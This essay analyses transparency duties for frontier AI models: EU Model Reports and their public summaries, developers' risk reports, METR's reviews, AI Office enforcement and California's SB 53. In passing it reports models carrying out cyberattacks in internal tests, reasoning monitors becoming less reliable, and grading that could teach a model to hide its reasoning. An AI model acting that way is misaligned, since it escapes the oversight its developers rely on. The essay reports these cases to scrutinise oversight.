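Under Measure 7.4, the provider attaches any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. If no outsider tested the model, the provider has to justify the lack of outside testing. Measure 7.5 concerns discoveries that could change the risks from AI more broadly, such as a technique that makes it easier to train models across scattered computers.

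A Model Report can be very detailed, though small and medium-sized companies may provide less detail. Unlike an EIA report, it does not have to cover the alternatives the provider considered, such as releasing the model only to vetted customers, or include a non-technical summary to accompany the full text. Any public summary is published instead of the full report.

### Delivery and updates

Measure 7.7 requires a provider to give the AI Office its model report by the time it places the model on the market. Only national security laws can justify redactions, so the provider cannot withhold trade secrets from the AI Office. It can send the report through a secure channel or provide a public link, so a company that publishes its full report can comply by sending the link.

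With the extension of 15 business days for providers acting in good faith, the full report on a model launched on Monday 7 September 2026 would be due by Monday 28 September. Until then, the AI Office would have an interim report with the provider's reasons for proceeding and any discoveries of wider importance. It might not have the test results, the samples or the description of the safeguards, which make up most of the evidence for those reasons.

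The AI Office does know something about the provider's approach beforehand. Each signatory has a general framework describing how it assesses risks and which risks it considers acceptable. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, then give the AI Office access within five business days.

Providers must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification no longer holds. Measure 7.6 gives examples, including a serious incident, a near miss, new tools that make the model more capable, and better tests that cast doubt on the earlier ones. If providers change the model deliberately, they must update the report before customers get the changed model. In other cases they have a "reasonable amount of time". They must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it.

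A provider can skip the six-monthly update for one of its most capable models if that model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the provider has identified. Each update includes a log of what changed and why.

### Measure 10.2, clause by clause

Measure 10.2 covers what the public gets. It consists of four sentences, and almost every phrase in them limits the duty.

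The measure begins with the condition "If and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", which governs both whether the provider publishes anything and how much. The glossary does not define "necessary", and the measure does not specify whose assessment counts. A provider can usually assess its own model without publishing anything. If outside researchers' assessments count too, publication will be necessary much more often, because those researchers cannot check information they have not seen.

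Reading the clause so narrowly that it never applies would be wrong, because the drafters would then have had no reason to list minimum contents.

The recitals also support a broader reading. Signatories accept that the chapter should be interpreted in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. If a signatory published the fact that its new model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, a hospital's security staff could prepare better for attacks, which would help to mitigate the risk.

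When the condition is met, signatories "will publish" summarised versions of their framework, the Model Report, and updates to either. The provider writes the summary itself. No deadline is set, so a summary could appear months after the model's launch without clearly breaching the measure.

The provider may then remove material on two grounds. The first is to avoid undermining the effectiveness of safety or security measures. The earlier drafts required a safety redaction to prevent a substantial increase in systemic risk, but that threshold was removed. The second is to protect "sensitive commercial information", which the glossary does not define. Unlike an authority refusing a request for environmental information, the provider does not have to mark what it has removed or give reasons to readers. Outside the company, normally only the AI Office can compare the summary with the full report.

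The summary must contain at least "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. A provider could meet this requirement by stating that it had tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks, found a moderate risk, and added filters and monitoring. It does not have to publish its methods, reasons for proceeding, sample outputs or the outside evaluators' reports. The food safety authority released considerably more in the glyphosate case, but readers still lacked the methods they needed to judge the tests.

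Finally, no summary of a Model Report is necessary if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Under Appendix 2, the comparison has three parts:

- The provider does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
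- The provider knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

This makes sense for a cheaper, smaller version of a model that is already on sale. A provider's most advanced new model should rarely qualify, because it will normally score higher than its predecessors. However, any model placed on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference model, provided that the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Such a model may never have had a Model Report, let alone a public summary, so the public could end up with no summary of either model.

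If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or give up the exemption. The provider must justify the exemption in its Model Report, which the public does not see. Someone who finds no summary on a provider's website therefore cannot tell whether the model was exempt, whether the provider considered publication unnecessary, or whether it broke its commitment.

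### Whether the summary is optional

The public summary is better described as conditional than optional. A signatory that recognises that publication is necessary to mitigate a risk, but publishes nothing, has broken its commitment. The Code uses weaker language where it means only to encourage something. But a company can avoid Measure 10.2 altogether by not signing the Code, and a signatory initially decides for itself whether publication is necessary.

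Measure 10.2 does not name anyone to review a provider's judgement about whether a summary is necessary. The task falls to the AI Office, which assesses whether signatories comply and can now rely on the Commission's enforcement powers. The AI Office could ask a provider why it had published nothing. Measure 10.1 should help because it requires providers to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, which arguably include a decision that publication would not mitigate any risk. The AI Office could also issue guidance on when a summary is necessary, since signatories accept that its guidance governs how they interpret the chapter.

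Members of the public have no procedure for making the AI Office do any of this. They are also absent from the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. According to the European Commission, the signatories set up the Taskforce and the AI Office chairs it. The AI Act's advisory forum, which is supposed to include civil society, did not yet exist in July 2025. In April 2026, organisations protested in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that the forum was still absent.

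The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with input from independent experts and other stakeholders. A review could restore the third draft's list of purposes or remove the condition, though existing signatories might then decline to sign the new version.

### Lay people and outside evaluators

The Code mentions people who are neither experts nor customers. Under Measure 3.1, signatories gather information about risks, and this information is not specific to a particular model. The last of the eight kinds of method listed includes "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations" and other participatory research into how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. Measure 3.5, on monitoring a model after its release, gives "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders" as an example, along with user feedback and anonymous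 reporting channels.

Measure 3.1 lists community consultations as an example of a research method, but does not give anyone a right to take part. A provider may rely on web searches and literature reviews instead if these are appropriate for the risk. If it organises a consultation, it chooses the participants and the questions, and need not show participants the Model Report or tell them what it did with their answers. The Code thus resembles the 1985 directive's preamble, in which the public appears mainly as a source of facts.

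Qualified outside evaluators have a much stronger position. Signatories must have independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is similarly safe or safer or they cannot find suitable evaluators despite an early search. After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Signatories choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria.

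Evaluators who follow certain rules can publish what they find after a model's release. The provider may not retaliate against them or delay publication by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance if the findings would materially increase the risk. The public might therefore learn more about a model from an evaluator's paper than from the provider's own summary. The paper's publication does not depend on what the provider considers necessary to publish, but an evaluator has to choose to investigate the question that worries the public.

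### One model, step by step

Suppose a signatory develops a model that is much better than its predecessors at finding software flaws. The table shows this model going through the same steps as the invented chemical plant.

| Step | Chemical plant | AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding out whether the rules apply | The law lists the type of plant, or the authority decides | The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion |
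| Settling what to study | The authority gives an opinion if the company asks | The provider studies four specified risks and any others it identifies |
| Writing the report | The company's experts | The provider, normally with tests by outside evaluators |
| Publishing the report | The authority publishes it before deciding | The full report goes to the AI Office; the provider publishes a summary if necessary |
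| Hearing the public | At least 30 days for comments | No comment period; the provider may consult people it chooses |
| Deciding | The authority grants or refuses consent | The provider decides that the risks are acceptable |
| Giving reasons | The authority publishes them and explains how it dealt with comments | The provider gives them to the AI Office |
| Going to court | Residents and associations with standing can challenge the permit | There is no permit to challenge |
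| Changing the project later | The public takes part again where appropriate | The provider updates its report, and the summary if necessary |

In the plant's case, the authority had to take the fishing association's survey into account. Suppose an association of hospitals finds, a week before the model's launch, that many of its members use old software of the kind the model is good at attacking. The association may not know the launch is coming. If it does, it can write to the provider or the AI Office, but neither has to reply or delay the launch. If an attack on a hospital followed, the provider would have to report its model's involvement to the AI Office and might have to revise its Model Report. The association would have no right to read the revised report, even if its warning had prompted the revision.

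## What developers filed and published, August 2025 to December 2026

By late 2026, a hospital association worried about an AI model's hacking abilities could read much about the model without asking anyone. Companies publish "system cards", which describe a model's tests and safeguards, and Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, the latest of which is 186 pages long. These documents cover much the same subjects as a Model Report, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the confidential text they leave out. There is some evidence for Anthropic's risk reports, because outside reviewers have read internal versions and described part of how they differ from the published ones.

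### Signatures and titles

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Code's safety chapter, but Meta did not sign the Code. The European Commission says that "most of the relevant providers" have signed and are implementing it. A signature does not prove that a company has filed a Model Report, because the safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

METR (2025), an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, released a template in August 2025 for the safety framework that the Code requires of signatories. The template has a part on Model Reports, and anyone can reuse it freely.

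The best-known safety documents of 2026 are OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's periodic risk report. Neither has "summarised Model Report" in its title. This need not be a breach, because the Code does not prescribe a title, and a system card could contain everything a public summary must. OpenAI went some way towards connecting its documents to the Code in July, when, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), it explained how its work on safety, security and transparency matches the Code.

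The title still matters to a reader who wants to know what to expect next time. A company that publishes a system card because it considers publication necessary under Measure 10.2 has accepted a commitment that the AI Office can enforce, while one that publishes out of habit can stop at any time.

### Two documents against the minimum

A public summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The table compares that minimum with what two documents from 2026 disclose.

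| | GPT-6 Astra system card | Anthropic's August 2026 risk report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | One released model | Several models, including unreleased ones that staff use internally |
| Risk assessment results | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Risk ratings, with the argument for each |
| Safeguards | Training to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring of the model's reasoning | Monitoring, isolated test environments, code review and protection against theft |
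| Beyond the minimum | A choice about how to score refusals, and an admission that monitoring became less reliable | Limitations of the argument, and the company's own mistakes |

Both documents go well beyond the minimum. The OpenAI card, for example, includes how refusals were scored, a detail that a high-level description would leave out. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refuses during a test of its abilities, testers cannot tell whether it was unable or unwilling to do the task. Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that OpenAI counted such refusals as successes because it preferred to overestimate the model's abilities rather than miss a dangerous one. Someone who saw only the final score might think the model had completed all those tasks.

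Developers check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI also disclosed that this had become harder and less reliable with Astra. It released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developer intended) as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of reliability. A summary could have listed "monitoring" among the safeguards and met the Code's minimum without mentioning that the monitoring had got worse.

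Martino Lena considers both decisions defensible, but she objects that OpenAI presents them as technical matters when each depends on a judgement about which mistakes are tolerable. Under the Code, providers owe an explanation at specified stages, but they decide what is relevant and how much to justify. She wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points in a model's development where such judgements arise, so that every provider has to say what it chose and why. That would make companies easier to compare without requiring the AI Office to set a standard for each choice. Outsiders would benefit much less if providers' explanations went only to the AI Office.

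Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes an argument in eight claims about misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that its tests have missed. It then argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some of these claims were wrong. Its confidence varies from claim to claim. It considers catastrophic harm from known problems "likely to be mitigated", but harm from an undetected and pervasive problem only "somewhat likely" to be. A critic can accept one claim and dispute another, which is hardly possible with a two-page summary.

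Anthropic also reports conduct that it might have preferred to keep quiet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out several episodes, including training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. In another, the company let its grading of models affect their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking.

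According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic used the report to reveal two unreleased successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model. Staff were already using the stronger one, called Model 2, to write software and generate training data. A Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, so the public learned about these models before the Code would have required Anthropic to describe them to the AI Office in such a report.

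The risk report is also narrower than a Model Report in the risks it covers. A Model Report has to cover large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, among other risks. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists Anthropic's three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Neither manipulation nor cyberattacks by criminals has its own threat model. A company may cover them in a model's system card, but the hospital association would then have to piece together from several documents what the AI Office should receive in one.

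In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE attributes the change to recent incidents in which the company's models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because of uncertainty.

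Before publication, Anthropic had Mythos 5 check the draft. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The check took 24 minutes, The Next Web reports, and the review opens with a disclosure of the conflict of interest. A review by the company's own product can hardly replace one by outsiders.

### What METR read in the internal versions

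METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the first one. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released that report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025 as practice for later obligations under the company's safety policy. They concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also shared an unredacted text for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the model Claude Opus 4.6 and covers the redactions in the public version.

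In its February 2026 risk report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone, but agreed with it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the outside review stood to give the public a better text.

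The review most relevant to secrecy came out on 20 October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the misalignment part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers made small corrections but changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments.

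Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They reached this view mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

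The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So a person who read only the public text could have reached the right answer with too much confidence in one of the reasons for it. Limited abilities are a temporary reason for safety, since each new model is meant to be more capable than the last, and safety will depend more on safeguards as abilities grow. Anyone judging whether next year's model will be safe needs to know how good the monitoring is, and the public version gave a misleadingly favourable account of it.

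I would not read much more into the case than that.

The reviewers judged the monitoring from a document without testing it, and outsiders cannot check their reading of the examples while the examples remain secret. Anthropic is also an unusual company to draw conclusions from, because it invited the reviewers in.

METR's next assessment involved much more access and many more redactions. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), from 12 August to 29 October Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of its training runs and interviews with researchers. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had set its own early warning threshold at double the pace of progress before AI began to help.

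In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

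The public sentence is consistent with the private estimate, but it made a close and uncertain call look like a clear negative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

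METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to keep back confidential details that might help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

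Under the terms of the assessment, METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such disclosures can also reassure readers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, METR could state that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. The Code does not require providers to include such statements in their public summaries.

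### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a team led from Stanford University, scores AI developers on how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover how developers build a model, what the model is like and how people use it, and a company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle.

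The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because the team revised its indicators and assessed a different group of companies. The index also covers more than whether a company has published its safety case. Many of the points are for information on training data, computing power and use after release, so a company can score well without having a model anywhere near the systemic-risk class.

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, expert reviewers grade companies in six areas, one of which is information sharing. In December 2025 they gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies, including Meta and xAI, a D or slightly lower. These grades cover safety practice as a whole, so a company could raise its grade without publishing more information.

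Neither index could have detected what METR found in October. Both depend largely on what companies publish or choose to tell scorers, and a scorer who sees a description of a monitoring system cannot know that the withheld examples make the system look weaker.

### The AI Office starts asking

The AI Office can obtain information that providers do not publish. Until August 2026 it could engage with providers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. On 2 August it gained the power to compel them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It can demand documents, test models itself and require a provider to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement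 Phase Begins* (2026).

The first formal requests went out on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information" but that the AI Office expected a lot of preparation. Providers were supposed to have worked out whether their models fell under the rules, drafted their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The AI Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

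Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site Euractiv, describes what the Commission wanted to know about the most advanced models:

- how companies protect their models and buildings, including against theft by people or by other AI systems
- what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations
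- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The accounts differ on how many companies had to answer which questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Nemko Digital describes the requests to more than 30 companies as a separate set about copyright, and says the questions on security went only to selected developers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Probably a large group received general questions and a much smaller group received the questions on safety.

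The Commission did not name the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they were recipients, and none had replied when it published its story. The Commission had released no findings by early September. The recipients' answers fall under Article 55(3), so the AI Office has to treat them as confidential.

As a result, the public knows the questions, which are good ones, but not the answers. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, then committed a few days later to having outside evaluators work inside the company. The AI Office can ask a provider to explain such decisions. When an environmental authority asks the company behind a chemical plant for more information, residents can request the reply under Directive 2003/4. To see an AI provider's reply, the hospital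 association would have to rely on the access-to-documents regulation, and its chances would be much less certain.

### California and New York

Europeans can also read documents that American state laws require companies to publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

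A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, broadly the risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report, which includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

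The main difference from Measure 10.2 is that the company must publish whether or not it considers publication necessary. It may redact text where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. But it must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

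Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Residents cannot obtain these reports and summaries by request because California's public records law does not apply to them.

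California does not routinely receive an unredacted safety case comparable to a Model Report, so the AI Office should know more about a model than California's officials do. However, the Californian public has a stronger claim to a published account than the European public does.

How much that account contains still depends on the company. Anthropic supplements its own safety policy with a separate "frontier compliance framework". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised this framework as weaker than the policy and said it had no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility and said the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

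New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It does not apply until 1 January 2027, so only California's duties are in force in early December 2026. Legislators have since amended the New York act to follow California's law closely, with a published framework, transparency reports and similar rules on redaction. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with the 15 days California usually allows.

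## Requests to open closed reports, 2023 to 2026

People who want to read what a company left out of its published report can ask the Commission for the full text under the access-to-documents regulation. Two disputes suggest how such requests might fare. In the first, the Commission refused to give a journalist the report in which the social network X assessed its own risks. That report resembles a Model Report because X wrote it about its own product and sent it to the Commission as its supervisor. In the second, the Commission adopted a regulation that makes the energy and water figures of individual data centres confidential. Data centres are part of AI's physical footprint, to which the Aarhus Convention applies.

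### Refusing a document without examining it

Officials normally have to read a requested document and decide, passage by passage, whether an exception applies. Under a general presumption of non-disclosure, they can instead identify the document's category, presume that releasing anything in that category would cause harm, and withhold the entire document.

The EU courts have accepted such presumptions for files on mergers, state subsidies, fraud investigations and possible breaches of EU law by member states, among others. A company that wants to buy a competitor must give the Commission its prices, costs and plans. Merger law does not let outsiders read that file, and this protection would achieve little if a rival could get the same papers through an access request.

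*Request for Internal Review under Title IV of the Aarhus Regulation*, by the environmental law organisation ClientEarth, sets out the courts' conditions for a presumption of confidentiality. The documents must be of the same kind, and secrecy must be necessary for the procedure to work properly. The institution must also consider any specific rules on who may see the file. The courts interpret the presumption strictly because it is an exception to the duty to examine each document.

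A requester can still try to show that a presumption does not cover a particular document, or that an overriding public interest requires its release. Both are difficult to show without having read the document.

### X's risk report

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children. They send the report to the Commission and must publish it within three months of receiving an independent audit. They may remove confidential information and passages that could endanger security or harm users, but must justify what they remove.

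X sent the Commission its first report on 14 September 2023. Alexander Fanta, a journalist, asked for it twelve days later. The Commission refused in November, citing X's commercial interests, and the next day Fanta asked it to reconsider. Fanta's *X's DSA risk assessment* (2023), the published correspondence, gives 30 November as the deadline for an answer, extendable by 15 working days. The Commission answered on 20 June 2024.

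By then the Commission had opened a formal investigation into X, partly because of the risk report's contents. It therefore gave protecting that investigation as a second reason for refusing, and relied on a general presumption without examining the report's individual passages.

Fanta complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. While the Ombudsman was looking into the complaint, X published a redacted version of the report on 27 November 2024, the legal deadline. Fanta objected that X had removed key parts, and the dispute continued over those passages.

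The European Commission argued that a risk report becomes part of its case file on a platform as soon as the Commission receives it. Under the DSA, only the parties concerned have a right to see that file, and officials are bound by professional secrecy. The Commission has much the same powers as in competition cases, including inspections and fines, and it considered the companies' commercial interests similar to those in such cases. It also worried that disclosure would make platforms reluctant to cooperate.

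It also argued that if officials released a report before the platform had published it, the platform could lose its chance to remove confidential passages. The Commission would have to consult the platform first. If the platform did not reply, officials would have to judge for themselves which passages could create security vulnerabilities, and the platform might sue them over the result.

The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, dated 3 November 2025, rejects the comparison with competition cases. Merger law keeps the file closed, whereas the DSA requires platforms to publish the risk report even while the Commission is investigating them. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, reasoned that a report the law requires a company to publish cannot be entirely confidential. She also noted that the investigation covered far fewer subjects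 than the report. Since platforms write about similar topics every year, a presumption against disclosure could keep the public from examining them for a long time.

She recommended that the Commission examine the report individually, including the passages X had removed, and explain specifically what harm would come from disclosing anything it still withheld.

The Commission refused the request. It argued that wanting to understand a platform's risks, or to check whether the platform obeys the law, is a private interest, and that many people sharing a private interest does not make it a public one. It said the public interest lay in the correct application of the DSA, which the Commission was best placed to assess. It added that it had not contested X's redactions.

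The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) closed the case on 7 May with a finding of maladministration. Anjinho, the Ombudsman, pointed out that any outside author might fail to answer a consultation, so the Commission's reasoning would prevent it from ever releasing a document written by someone else. Even when a company does reply, officials must make their own assessment. She also thought that risks such as identity theft, sexual violence and violations of children's rights could hardly be a private matter, and that the fast development of AI tools increased the public interest in timely information. She did not expect platforms to stop cooperating, because the law requires them to and the Commission can fine them if they refuse.

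Anjinho's answer on consultation seems conclusive, since officials are expected to assess other people's commercial secrets under the access-to-documents regulation. The Commission's point about timing is stronger. In June 2024 X had not yet published anything and an investigation was open. The courts accept presumptions against disclosure for some investigations, as they did in ClientEarth's fisheries case. But early release was no longer a concern once X published its version, and the Commission still would not examine the removed passages.

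The Ombudsman's finding does not bind the Commission. She can recommend, criticise and report to the Parliament, but only the EU courts can annul a refusal. A requester has about two months to sue, and a complaint to the Ombudsman does not extend that time. More than two and a half years after his request, Fanta had a finding in his favour but still had only the redacted report that everyone else had. A provider updating a Model Report every six months would have produced five new versions in that time.

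### The Commission's list of presumptions

While the complaint about X was pending, the European Commission (2024) added presumptions of confidentiality to its rules of procedure. It did so in Decision 2024/3080 of 4 December 2024, through an annex on how it applies the access-to-documents regulation. Article 4(2) of the annex lists categories of documents that the Commission presumes to be confidential, including documents in procedures under the DSA, opinions of its Legal Service, and documents in ongoing authorisation proceedings, such as those for a pesticide ingredient. The Commission will reject a request for any document in the listed categories unless the requester demonstrates an overriding public interest.

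The Commission does not need such a list to apply a presumption, since it had already refused Fanta's request without one. It has also relied on analogies elsewhere. In correspondence published as *All material relating to interpretation of the DMA* (2025), a requester describes the Commission's refusal to release any documents from a case against Meta under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies. The Commission compared the case file to those in merger, antitrust and state aid cases.

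In early February 2025 ClientEarth asked the Commission to reconsider the new rules, under a procedure in the Aarhus Regulation that lets environmental organisations challenge an institution's acts. It argued that legal opinions differ too much for a single presumption to cover them all, and that the courts had repeatedly favoured releasing opinions on draft laws. It said the courts had also expressly found that no presumption applied to authorisation files in some procedures, including those for hazardous chemicals. It also argued that allowing only EU citizens and residents to request documents was contrary to the Aarhus Convention's ban on discrimination.

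These objections rest on the access-to-documents regulation ranking above the annex. Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation, whereas the Commission alone adopted the annex. The Commission can organise how its staff answer requests, but it cannot give the public fewer rights than the regulation does.

The Commission kept the rules, and ClientEarth went to court on 22 September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025). That November, the Ombudsman noted that ClientEarth's case and an earlier one, *De Capitani and Others*, were before the General Court, and declined to take a position on the rules until the court had ruled. But she cited a judgment against the Council in which the General Court held that an institution's duties under the access-to-documents regulation cannot depend on acts that the institution itself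 adopts.

A victory for ClientEarth might not help people who want reports by technology companies, because the organisation did not contest the entry on the DSA in its request for review. It contested the entries on legal opinions and authorisation files, the limits on rebutting a presumption, and how long a presumption lasts.

### Energy and water figures for data centres

Requesters should have a stronger position on data centres, because the Convention's definition of environmental information clearly covers energy use. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to publish figures such as their energy and water use, except for information that other laws protect as trade secrets or as confidential.

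The Commission then drafted a regulation on how operators should report these figures to a European database. In *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) trace the origin of one of its clauses for Investigate Europe, a team of journalists. The December 2023 draft provided for publication "in aggregated form". In early 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed the same new article, which classified all information on individual data centres as confidential. They wanted to prevent people from obtaining it through access requests.

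In March 2024 the Commission published a final text that contained the article almost word for word. It requires the Commission and national governments to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". It also classifies such information as affecting the commercial interests of owners and operators. In early 2025 a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them of this duty.

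Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could breach EU transparency rules. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the Compliance Committee, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, considered the clause a clear violation of the Aarhus Convention. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection.

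Irion identifies the main legal weakness, because the Convention expects officials to consider the public interest before they protect a commercial secret. Some of the figures may deserve protection, since a competitor could perhaps estimate a company's computing capacity from its electricity use. It is harder to see what a competitor would gain from knowing how much drinking water a building uses in a region short of water. The clause treats both figures alike and does not let officials weigh the public interest against commercial secrecy.

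The Commission told Investigate Europe that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Its spokeswoman, Anna-Kaisa Itkonen, rejected "the accusation of ad verbatim copy-pasting of industry lobbying", according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). The Commission is partly right, because the December draft's plan to publish only totals implies that it would not publish the figures for each site. But the draft did not go further and declare those figures confidential if somebody asked for them. Microsoft said it supported greater transparency and was taking further steps towards openness while protecting confidential business information.

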